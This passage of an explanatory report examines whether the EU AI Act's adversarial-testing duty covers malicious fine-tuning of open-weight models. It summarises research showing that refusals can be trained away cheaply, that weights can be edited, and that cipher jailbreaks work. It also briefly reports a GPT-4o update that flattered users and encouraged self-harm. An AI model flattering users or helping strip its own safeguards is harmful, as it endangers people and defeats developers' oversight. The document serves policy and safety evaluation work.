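# Must Adversarial Testing of Open-Weight AI Models Include Malicious Fine-Tuning?

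## What are open weights, and what is malicious fine-tuning?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change because its weights, the parameters learned in training, are public. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI published in August 2025. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests before publishing them, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, which means training them further on new data. Malicious fine-tuning is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests or become better at harmful tasks.

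The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, which roughly means trying to make them fail as an attacker would. Lawyers and researchers disagree on whether this covers only the released version or also the versions an attacker could make from it. The disagreement depends on a few technical facts about weights and the meaning of a few legal terms.

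### Weights and training

A language model is a network of simple calculating units in many layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Text enters the network as numbers, passes through the layers, and comes out as a set of probabilities for the next piece of text. The software that runs this calculation is fairly generic. The differences between models, including what they can do and what they refuse to do, come mostly from the weights.

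The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of responding to requests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on sample answers, or use reinforcement learning to make outputs more likely if they score well with human raters or automatic checks. Most refusals come from this stage, when developers train the model to decline dangerous requests.

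"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights don't release the training code or data, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. An attacker can still fine-tune the model using only the weights and a new set of examples.

### Why more training can undo safety training

In its simplest form, fine-tuning searches for weights θ that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

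L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | x; θ)

The loss is the average, over the N examples, of the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model with weights θ gives the desired answer y to the prompt x. The loss is large when the model assigns the desired answers low probability and close to zero when it assigns them probability close to 1. At each step, the algorithm calculates which direction to shift each weight to reduce the loss, then shifts it slightly.

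The formula is the same whatever the training is for. If x is a dangerous request and y is a refusal, lowering the loss is safety training. If someone replaces the refusal with a compliant answer, the same procedure trains the model to comply instead. Suppose, to simplify, that a model can only refuse or comply, and that after safety training it refuses 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. With compliance as the target, the loss starts at −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Once further training has lowered the loss to 0.1, the model complies about nine times in ten. Reinforcement learning can also be used for either purpose, since an attacker can reward compliance just as a developer can reward refusals.

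That explains why the reversal is possible, but not why it should take so little fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues: fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top, so a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives what the wrapper covered. On this account, a refusal is a learned habit of not using knowledge that the model gained in pre-training and still holds in its weights. The word "rarely" leaves room for exceptions, but the account fits the small amounts of data that attacks need. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that fewer than 100 examples can reverse even techniques designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

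### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Refusals are only one kind of protection, and others do not involve the weights at all. Developers can place safeguards in a model or in the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

The safeguards inside a model's weights include refusals and sometimes gaps in knowledge. A developer may filter texts on, say, virology out of the training data so that the model never learns them, or may try to suppress the knowledge afterwards with methods known as unlearning. Outside the weights, developers run filters on prompts and answers, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, verify customers' identities and ban those who break the rules.

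Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's servers. Developers can publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who runs the model on their own machine can easily disable the filter.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|
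| Refusals | In the weights | Still work, until someone trains them away |
| Knowledge missing from the training data | In the weights, as a gap | Gap remains; an attacker has to train the knowledge in or supply it with the prompt |
| Input and output filters | In software around the model | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans | On the developer's servers | Gone |

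Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, state more starkly that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Taken literally, this is too narrow, because a gap in the model's knowledge also remains in the released weights, and the same framework ranks filtering the training data among the most durable defences. But a developer who has relied on filters and account bans to keep a hosted model safe still cannot count on either once the weights are public.

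Removing a refusal exposes knowledge already in the model, while filling a gap requires training it on something new. However, users can also get around a gap without any training. Casper and colleagues report that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

### What fine-tuning can do to a released model

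Anti-refusal training is malicious fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing requests without making it more skilled. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers did this to the company's own gpt-oss by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning of the training settings, the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers call the resulting model "helpful-only", meaning it follows instructions without safety refusals.

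Harmful-capability training aims to improve the model's dangerous skills. In the same study, the researchers then trained gpt-oss for biology with web browsing, and for cybersecurity in a terminal environment using capture-the-flag exercises (puzzles in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string). This training requires data from the dangerous field, which anti-refusal training mostly doesn't need. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining such data would hinder an attacker.

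Safeguards can also disappear without an attacker. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on medical notes, or a law firm that fine-tunes one on contracts, may unintentionally remove some of its refusals. Tse and colleagues list this among the accident risks of open weights, citing evidence that benign and commonly used datasets can erode a model's safety training. One possible reason is that the loss function measures only the examples in the new data. If these contain no dangerous requests, the loss doesn't penalise a change in the weights that happens to weaken refusals.

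Attackers can also fine-tune some closed models. Some companies let customers do this through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to the company's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections this way. It adds that removing them is far cheaper, and cannot be undone, when the weights are public. With an API, the company runs the training, so it can inspect the data and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

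Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal workings that weakens safeguards or adds harmful capability. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form, but attackers can also edit particular weights, prune (delete) parts of the network, merge the model with another, or steer its internal activity while it runs.

### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked people to switch, but it could not have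 changed or deleted the copies they already held.

Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a takedown does little against a motivated person, who can look for a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Modified versions spread the same way. If one skilled team strips the safeguards and publishes the result, people who know nothing about fine-tuning can download and run it.

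A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Some developers respond by releasing in stages. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The order matters for any testing duty. If a fault comes to light in a hosted model after launch, the developer can still fix it for every user, whereas for an open-weight model the last test that can change what people download is the one before publication.

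### The legal terms

The EU published the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The duties fall on the provider, which Article 3 defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". A company that gives the weights away can still be a provider, but only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

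Additional duties apply to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models). These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or that the Commission designates as equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 uses training computation as a proxy and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Working together, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would reach that threshold in just under twelve days.

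The threshold may change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross it within months.

### What "testing the model" could mean

For a systemic-risk model with open weights, a provider could understand the instruction to test the model in at least three ways.

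Prompt-only testing varies the inputs and leaves the weights unchanged. Testers put dangerous requests in cipher, translate them into languages that were scarce in the training data, or split them into innocent-looking parts, and record how often the model complies. This measures how hard it is to prompt the released version into causing harm. An outside attacker can attempt little else against a hosted model without a fine-tuning service. Tse and colleagues argue that input-output tests of an open-weight model show only a lower bound on its worst behaviour.

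Testing with safeguards removed measures what a model can do when it no longer refuses. Testers use either a helpful-only version or a released model that has undergone anti-refusal training. A model that refuses every question about pathogens might appear safe in prompt-only testing but prove to know a great deal about them once its safeguards are removed.

Testing after harmful-capability training goes further by examining what someone with data, computing power and skill could turn the model into. A model that knew little about pathogens at release might learn about them through such training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to assess an open-weight model by the capability a well-resourced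 actor could extract from it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act refers only to "adversarial testing of the model", which could describe any of these kinds of testing.

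## How easily do fine-tuning attacks remove safeguards?

Research since 2023 has shown that refusals are easy to train away. It is less clear how much more fine-tuning can draw out of a model than a good jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get round the model's refusals. The answer depends on the model and on the kind of safeguard. Both points matter because prompt-only testing would tell a provider most of what it needs to know if refusals were hard to train away, or if prompts could already draw out everything that fine-tuning can.

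### The 2023 experiments

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions paired with compliant answers. This took about an hour on one graphics processor. They then asked each model 200 new questions from three categories of harm absent from the fine-tuning examples. Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had trained for safety on about 100,000 examples, went from answering none of these questions to answering nearly all. Its average score on six general benchmarks fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. The fine-tuning examples were all in English, but the model also answered most of the questions in Chinese and French.

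*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning on 10 examples was enough to undermine the safeguards of Llama-2-7B-Chat and a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service cost less than $0.20. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5, and only answers graded 5 counted as harmful. Fine-tuning the models on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, also weakened their safeguards, though much less.

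| Study | Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0% | 99.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Falcon-7B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 25.5% | 99.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
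| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% |

The open models in these experiments were small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with under $200 of computing.

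### Newer and larger models

To study the effect of model size, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuned five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. After fine-tuning, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

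The researchers multiplied the two figures to estimate how much dangerous help a model would actually give:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The score multiplies a model's accuracy by its compliance rate, so a model with 85% accuracy scores 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%. With the safeguards on, four of the five models scored below 0.05, and a tester who left the refusals in place would have seen almost no difference between the 1-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models. With the safeguards off, larger models scored higher. The score is only a rough proxy because the test questions are harmless in themselves, and a model might do worse on dangerous ones.

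Fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, without training, left the quality of the answers about the same.

An attack with badly chosen training settings can make a model look more resistant to tampering than it is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of attack and model. It covered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine forms of tampering, two of which used only harmless data. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a grader based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

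Under its most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions with defences meant to withstand such attacks. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. When the researchers dropped the condition on general ability, full fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B look very harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, which would make it of little use to an attacker.

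Hossain and colleagues also tested the attack on two larger models, using 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. *Cleave* (2026) reports that editing the weights of GLM-320B, a still larger model, raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 56 percentage points while preserving general ability.

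Most of the detailed evidence still comes from small models, especially from the Llama and Qwen families. But the results for larger models give no sign that size protects them, and OpenAI removed refusals from its own gpt-oss just as easily. Removing the capabilities that refusals restrict is much harder. None of the removal methods in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) met all of the study's requirements.

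### Why changing the weights can show more than prompting

Testing a model only with prompts shows that its worst behaviour is at least as bad as what testers observed, but it could be worse, because nobody can try every prompt. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, than particles in the known universe. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose testing models the way engineers test buildings, under heavier loads than they expect them to bear. For a language model, this would mean attacking its weights or internal activity.

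To see whether such attacks find more, they used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. They saved the model at eight points during each method and added one model published by another team, for a total of 65. In a separate experiment, they used nine published versions of the same Llama model. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth would comply with any request.

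Each model faced eleven attacks. Five worked through the prompt. In three of these, an algorithm searched for effective strings of text. In the fourth, a language model wrote and refined the wording, and the researchers wrote the fifth by hand. The other six were tampering attacks. Two disturbed the model's internal activity, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning attack used only harmless text. The other two used biology papers or, for the refusal-trained models, examples of compliance with harmful requests.

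On WMDP-Bio, the original model answered 70% of questions correctly, while random guessing would score about 25%. The best model from each of eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest prompt attacks raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%, but the strongest tampering attacks brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth, built with a method designed to resist tampering, reached only 36%, but it had lost much of its ability to write fluently. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning recovered more than 25 percentage points.

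Most of these models still contained much of the knowledge on the subject or could relearn it almost at once, but a tester who had only tried prompts would have concluded that they contained little. Either retained knowledge or fast relearning would matter to someone deciding whether to publish the weights.

Che and colleagues also tested whether the success of tampering attacks could predict the success of prompt attacks. Models that were vulnerable to pruning, harmless fine-tuning or disturbances of their internal activity tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks too. Malicious fine-tuning predicted prompt attacks less consistently, but it worked well as a cautious estimate, because the better of the two malicious fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also supplied a private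 prompt attack that the researchers building the defences couldn't see. Malicious fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success rates, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. The prompt attacks' success rates were the most closely related, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, while those of the tampering attacks were generally less correlated. A tester who has already run several prompt attacks may therefore learn little from another, and could learn more by changing the weights. But when four attacks were used to predict a model's worst result under prompting, including tampering attacks raised the correlation only modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

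These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model and its variants, and the pattern was weaker for refusals. Fine-tuning matched or beat the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine versions, but nine were too few to establish a reliable correlation. Fine-tuning also did not tend to beat Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that uses several conversation turns. Prompting fell furthest behind fine-tuning when developers had tried to remove knowledge from the model, but a strong enough jailbreak could match fine-tuning when they had only taught the model to refuse.

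### Do jailbreak prompts already achieve the same?

That result supports an objection to fine-tuning tests. If a jailbreak can get past the refusals, a provider could test with good jailbreaks instead of fine-tuning the model.

Until recently, the usual reply was that jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics. All eight jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

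This reply is much weaker for the strongest models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and a more capable model can decode it and still answer well. The strongest automated attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

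These results apply to a careful attacker, since the researchers tried ten phrasings of each question and kept the best score. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test where the model had to act as an agent, the average loss was 40%. But fine-tuning can also reduce a model's ability, as the trivia scores in Dombrowski and colleagues showed, so it is no longer clear which route preserves more of it.

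Fine-tuning removes safeguards more reliably than jailbreak prompts alone. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) compared jailbreak prompts on untouched models with the same prompts on models fine-tuned to be susceptible to them. The models included versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude that customers could fine-tune through an API. The prompts generally had limited effect on the untouched models, but after fine-tuning, the most effective type of prompt came close to the maximum StrongREJECT score on nearly every model. Of the four OpenAI models checked on MMLU, a general knowledge test, three kept roughly their original scores and GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability.

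Fine-tuning takes more computation than copying a jailbreak from the internet, but it can take far less than finding a new one by automated search. In experiments by Che and colleagues, automated search took between 630 and 25,600 forward passes, each a single run of the model over some text. Their fine-tuning attacks took 1 to 16 forward passes, plus as many backward passes to work out the changes to the weights. The comparison is rough because the texts differed in length. Murphy and colleagues put the average fine-tuning run on an open-weight model at 15 minutes on H100 chips, which are common in data centres. An attacker needs to fine-tune the model only once, whereas a jailbreak adds text to every request. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, models tended to lose more ability the more text a jailbreak added.

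The objection is right about models that protect dangerous knowledge only by refusing requests. With such a model, a tester with an excellent jailbreak may measure nearly the same capability as a tester who has removed the refusals. A jailbreak also keeps working longer on a downloaded model than on a hosted one, since nobody can patch the copy or ban the user.

A tester can't easily tell whether a jailbreak is excellent. If a jailbreak gets poor answers, the model may lack the capability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Anti-refusal training removes much of that doubt for very little money. Jailbreaks also recovered little of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, and they don't train a model in anything new. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats analysis of harms under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement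 for worst-case assessment of open-weight models.

### Modified models in circulation

Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but they can download a model that someone else has already removed the safeguards from. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such models, all deliberately altered, that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, most of them repackaged to run on consumer hardware. At least 1,055 accounts had published originals, and 61% of those accounts had published only one.

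People published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, when a free tool automated the work, and about 338 a month afterward. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The totals are approximate because 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the entries and counted repositories, several of which may hold the same weights.

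An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The total of about 179 million downloads is not a reliable measure of demand for models stripped of their safeguards, because the most downloaded entry, with 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safety training. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the 11,598 as breaking its content policy.

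The number of models with their safeguards removed is also relevant to the jailbreak objection, because people keep making and repackaging these models even though jailbreak prompts are free. Presumably they find it more convenient to use a model that answers without a jailbreak.

It is harder to establish what people do with uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended one. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the largest group of these were general chatbots. The figures cover what the software is for and don't measure how many people it has harmed.

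The evidence of actual harm is clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

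## What does Article 55 of the AI Act require to be tested?

Article 55 requires adversarial testing of every systemic-risk model, including those with open weights, but it doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning. A narrow reading requires the provider to test only the weights it publishes, while a broad reading also requires it to test the modified versions an attacker could foreseeably make from them. The broad reading fits the Act better where the attacker only removes the model's refusals, but it has weaker support where the attacker trains the model to have harmful capabilities. No court has ruled on either kind of fine-tuning.

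### The wording of the testing duty

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to perform model evaluation using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model with a view to identifying and ...".

Adversarial testing is one part of "model evaluation", and the Act defines neither term. Even if a provider persuaded a court that adversarial testing means only attacking a model through its prompts, it would still have to explain why its evaluation of the model could leave out fine-tuning.

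The wording on protocols and tools can support either side. A provider could object that researchers have not yet agreed on a standard protocol for fine-tuning attacks. But its methods must also reflect the state of the art, which by 2026 included published tools such as TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit. Annex XI, which lists what providers must document, weakens the objection further because it allows evaluations based on public protocols and tools "or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies". A provider who finds no suitable public protocol can therefore use another method. Because the state of the art changes, the same wording may require a test in 2026 that it did not require in 2024.

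Under Article 53, providers must also keep technical documentation that covers testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could see from this documentation if a provider had skipped fine-tuning tests.

Article 55 refers to testing "the model", not the system around it. A provider that tested only its own chatbot, with all the filters running, would learn little about how the model behaves without them. That is a serious gap when anyone can download the model and run it without the filters. But the phrase doesn't make clear whether a copy with changed weights is still "the model", and the two readings differ mainly on this point.

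The phrase "with a view to" describes an aim, so a provider whose competent tests miss a danger has not necessarily broken the rule. A provider that left out a well-known route to serious harm would be harder to defend, because its tests would hardly have been designed to find such risks.

### Which risks count as systemic

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on society as a whole or on people's rights, health, safety or security. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means the businesses and people who build on a model after its provider releases it.

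Anti-refusal training only exposes knowledge the model already has, so the resulting risk seems specific to the model's capabilities. Harmful-capability training is harder to classify because part of the danger comes from data the attacker supplies. A provider could argue that this part of the risk is specific to the data. The AI Office could respond that a weaker model trained on the same data would be far less dangerous.

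The words "reasonably foreseeable" apply to the negative effects, so foreseeing that somebody will remove the refusals isn't enough. Any provider can foresee this after three years of published attacks, and with thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face. Whether large-scale harm would follow depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, and a provider can't judge that well without testing a version that doesn't refuse.

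Article 55 doesn't use the phrase "foreseeable misuse", though people who favour the broad reading often use it. Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for AI systems.

Under Article 55(1)(b), providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, "including their sources", that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. For an open-weight model, that can happen when the provider publishes the weights. If someone then downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses the result to plan an attack, the risk stems at least partly from the publication. This is true even if the modified copy is legally a new model, so the dispute about what "the model" means largely doesn't affect point (b).

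However, point (b) requires an assessment, which need not involve an attack. A provider might read the research, assume that malicious fine-tuning will remove its model's refusals, and work out the consequences. It would need to know what the model can do without refusals, but it could learn that from a helpful-only version made during development. Under point (b) alone, a provider has to take malicious fine-tuning into account but may not have to carry any out.

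The other duties in Article 55 add less. Under point (d), providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. That can stop someone from stealing the weights before release, but it does little once anyone can download them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observed in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that legal scholars had previously written little about these parts of the Act.

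### The recitals and Annex XI

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislature explains its reasons. Recital 110 of the AI Act is the one most relevant to malicious fine-tuning. It lists factors that influence systemic risks, including "release and distribution strategies, the potential to remove guardrails" and conditions of misuse.

"Guardrails" is a loose word for safeguards. "Remove" describes fine-tuning better than jailbreaking, because fine-tuning permanently removes a guardrail from that copy of the model, while a jailbreak gets past it for one conversation. The phrase also comes directly after release strategies, which suggests that the legislature had open weights in mind. In the same recital, the legislature wrote that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model" and drew attention to the ways models could lower "barriers to entry"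 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

According to Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". They should test it adversarially, using their own staff or independent outsiders as appropriate. Evaluation before release is especially important for open weights, because the provider can't withdraw them later. Providers should also assess risks continuously, monitor models after release and cooperate with "relevant actors along the AI value chain". A provider's responsibility evidently continues after release, but this doesn't imply that the provider must test in advance everything that other people might do with the model.

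Annex XI requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to describe, where applicable, the measures it has put in place for "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming), model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Red teaming means having people play the attacker. The annex lists fine-tuning under model adaptations, so the wording doesn't imply that the red team has to fine-tune the model. The fine-tuning is most naturally the provider's own, since it is listed with alignment, which is work that a provider does to make its model behave as intended. The annex therefore helps the AI Office find out how the provider trained the model, but it gives the broad reading little support.

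### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from having to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution".

This exemption "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", and even where it applies, it does not cover the testing duty in Article 55. The legislature wrote in Recital 104 that when a model presents a systemic risk, an open-source licence is not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" with the Act.

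So providers of open and closed systemic-risk models have the same duty, but it can require different tests because attackers have different options. If a company keeps its weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning service, outsiders can change them only after stealing them. Anyone can change published weights, and a licence must permit this to qualify for the open-source exemption in Article 53(2). Since the legislature made that permission a condition of the exemption, it can hardly have overlooked modification.

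### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. But none of its 43 numbered amendments to the Act changed Article 55, the definition of systemic risk, Annex XI or the open-source exemption.

The Omnibus changed only one provision in the chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve such a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given it general validity. The legislature explained that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a provider complies with the law. The Code of Practice contains more detail on testing than the Act, but it cannot determine what Article 55 means.

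For comparison, an amendment to another part of the Act has, since 2 December 2026, prohibited certain AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the provider did not intend a system to generate such material, the ban applies only if that output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

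In the new provision, the legislature stated how far a provider must anticipate changes made by others. This limit could support the narrow reading by suggesting that EU law doesn't expect providers to answer for heavily modified versions. But it supports the opposite inference at least as well, because the legislature wrote an express limit when it wanted one and left Article 55 without any. The legislature also had more reason to limit the new provision, which can keep a product off the market, than to limit a duty to run tests. Still, a court might not give the limit much weight, because the legislature wrote it two years after Article 55, for AI systems and for a different kind of rule.

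Even such a limit might not exclude anti-refusal training, because the Omnibus doesn't define "significant" and it is debatable whether an hour of fine-tuning on 100 examples would count as significant.

### The two readings

| Test of an open-weight model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only testing | Required | Required |
| Testing with safeguards removed | Optional | Required |
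| Testing after harmful-capability training | Optional | Required where such training, and serious harm from it, are reasonably foreseeable |

On the narrow reading, "the model" is the particular set of weights that the provider places on the market. Changing the weights produces another model, which the provider neither made nor released. Recital 97 supports this reading, since it describes models that others may modify or fine-tune "into new models". Recital 109 does too, since it says that someone who fine-tunes a model should have obligations only for that change. On this reading, if the Act makes the modifier responsible for the modification, it would be odd to make the original provider test for it as well.

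The narrow reading is also more practical, because the provider knows exactly what it has to test. With enough data and computing power, an attacker could train a model to do almost anything. If every possible modified version counted as "the model", the provider could never finish testing.

On the broad reading, fine-tuning is something an attacker does to the model, much like writing a jailbreak. Engineers who wreck a car in a crash test still learn about the car that the manufacturer sells. In the same way, a tester who removes a model's refusals in a few minutes and finds detailed knowledge of pathogens has learned something about the released weights, because nearly all of that knowledge was already in them.

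This answer works best for anti-refusal training. If a tester instead trains a model on a large specialist dataset, much of what the model can then do may come from the data, and it is more natural to call the result a new model. The broad reading would not require endless testing, because it covers only attacks and effects that a provider can reasonably foresee. That limit is less precise than a fixed set of weights, and people will disagree about where it lies.

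### How a court would choose between them

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what EU law means. In *Merck*, a 1983 judgment on customs rules, it held that a court interpreting a provision must consider its wording, its context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to. The Court still uses this approach.

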